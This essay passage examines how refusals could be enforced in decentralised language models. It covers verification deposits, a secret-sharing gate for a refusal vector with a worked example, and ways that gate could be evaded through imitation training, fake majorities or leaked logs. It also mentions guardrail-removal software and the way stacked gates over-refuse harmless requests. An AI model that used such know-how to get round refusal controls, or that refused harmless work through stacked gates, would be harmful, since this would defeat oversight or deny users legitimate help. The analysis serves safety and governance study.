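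A network also needs a way to penalize operators whose machines are caught returning incorrect outputs. *Petals* (2022), which describes an early system for sharing a model among volunteers, suggests that machines could deposit points as a pledge that their outputs were correct. "Bounty hunters" would send requests to different machines to look for errors. The risk of losing the deposit could deter operators who want to earn something from the network.

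Verification methods cannot constrain someone who downloads a model and runs it at home. They were designed for customers who want the service they paid for, and a person who wants a harmful answer has no reason to complain when the model fails to refuse.

### Goertzel's proposal to split the decision

*Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* (Ben Goertzel, 2026) proposes preventing any one machine in a network from deciding alone, rather than checking each machine afterwards. Goertzel and his colleagues at SingularityNET are building a decentralised AI system, and he worries that somebody could copy part of it and give the copy selfish or harmful goals. He would divide the system's most valuable control decisions among many machines, using two existing techniques. Secret sharing splits information into shares that reveal nothing separately. Multiparty computation lets the machines calculate with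 their shares without recombining them.

The gate for a refusal vector makes a simple example. Suppose the gate scores a request by multiplying its activations $h$ by a secret direction $w=(2,1)$. The network splits $w$ into three shares that add up to it and gives each to a different machine. For a request with $h=(1,3)$, the machines compute:

| Machine | Share of $w$ | Share multiplied by $h$ |
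|---|---|---|
| A | (5, −3) | −4 |
| B | (−4, 6) | 14 |
| C | (1, −2) | −5 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 5 |

The total, 5, is the correct score, though no machine has seen $w$. All three machines have to take part in this version. Goertzel would require only a large enough group, with more machines for more dangerous tasks. For example, a question that draws on biology and chemistry might need trusted machines from both fields as well as independent validators. Together they would output a single narrow instruction, such as to look up a particular premise next or to refuse the task.

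Anyone with a complete language model on their own machine could ignore that instruction, just as they could ignore a vector. Goertzel's proposal avoids this only if the system can't do its most dangerous work without the rest of the network. He hopes to achieve that with a system that reasons by explicit logical steps. The hard part of such reasoning is choosing the next step, and he wants to split up the rules for choosing, which the system learns from experience in many fields. An ordinary language model has no comparable part to hold back. The closest option is to split up its layers, but people could then try to collect them.

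Goertzel acknowledges several gaps. A group with proper authority can still ask a harmful question and get a harmful answer, so the system would need refusal policies anyway. Someone could observe enough of its decisions to train an imitation. One person could pose as many participants to create a false majority, and a carelessly kept log file could expose the secret. The protection would also be weak at first, before the network had learned much that a copy would lack. He adds that people would still need working decentralised government during the transition to very advanced AI.

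He says his mathematical work on the idea is just getting started, and he reports no experiments. Nobody appears to have tried it with control vectors. A shared gate would be a reasonable first test because the calculation is small and most of the model could run normally.

### Who would choose the refusals

Somebody has to write the list of refusals that each of these schemes enforces, and for a hosted model, the company does. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing models' guardrails, told NPR that "this very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that the result is a stifling intellectual climate. He has a point even if his software is dangerous, because the steps that make a model refuse questions about nerve agents would also make it refuse questions about a banned political party.

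With open weights, each operator can choose what its model refuses. A poison control centre can allow questions about overdoses that a school blocks, and both can use the same refusal vector with different gates. In *Local AI Governance*, Sokhansanj (2025) recommends a system with several centres of authority and a role for communities, rather than one regulator. A community could agree on a short list of refusals, publish the vectors and gates, and let its members add their own, though nothing would force outsiders to join.

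Deciding what to refuse is harder in a split model because each request passes through many people's machines. If each owner adds a gate with its own list of what to refuse, any one gate can block a request. Ten gates that each wrongly refuse 1% of harmless requests, independently, would together refuse almost 10% of them. Requiring several gates to agree would reduce these mistakes but also let more harmful requests through. The participants therefore have to settle on a common list and on who may vote. Giving each machine a vote favours whoever can afford the most machines, while giving each person a vote requires some way of telling people apart.

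Decentralisation also has benefits that a perfect refusal system on a company's servers wouldn't provide. Tse and colleagues list privacy, offline use, better service for neglected languages, and more competition. Security teams can run a model on their own equipment and adapt it to their defences. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, and research on steering depends on open weights. Michigan Public reports that even models without guardrails have legitimate uses, such as helping the police simulate a terrorist attack.

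Decentralisation also protects against bad central decisions. If a single company controls the vector, one mistaken or malicious change affects every user at once, and users can't undo it. When thousands of operators decide separately, they can reject a harmful refusal, though some will also drop useful ones. Which danger is worse depends on the model. If it can't do much damage, letting operators drop a vector adds little risk. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from it, and withhold the weights if that version crosses a red line.
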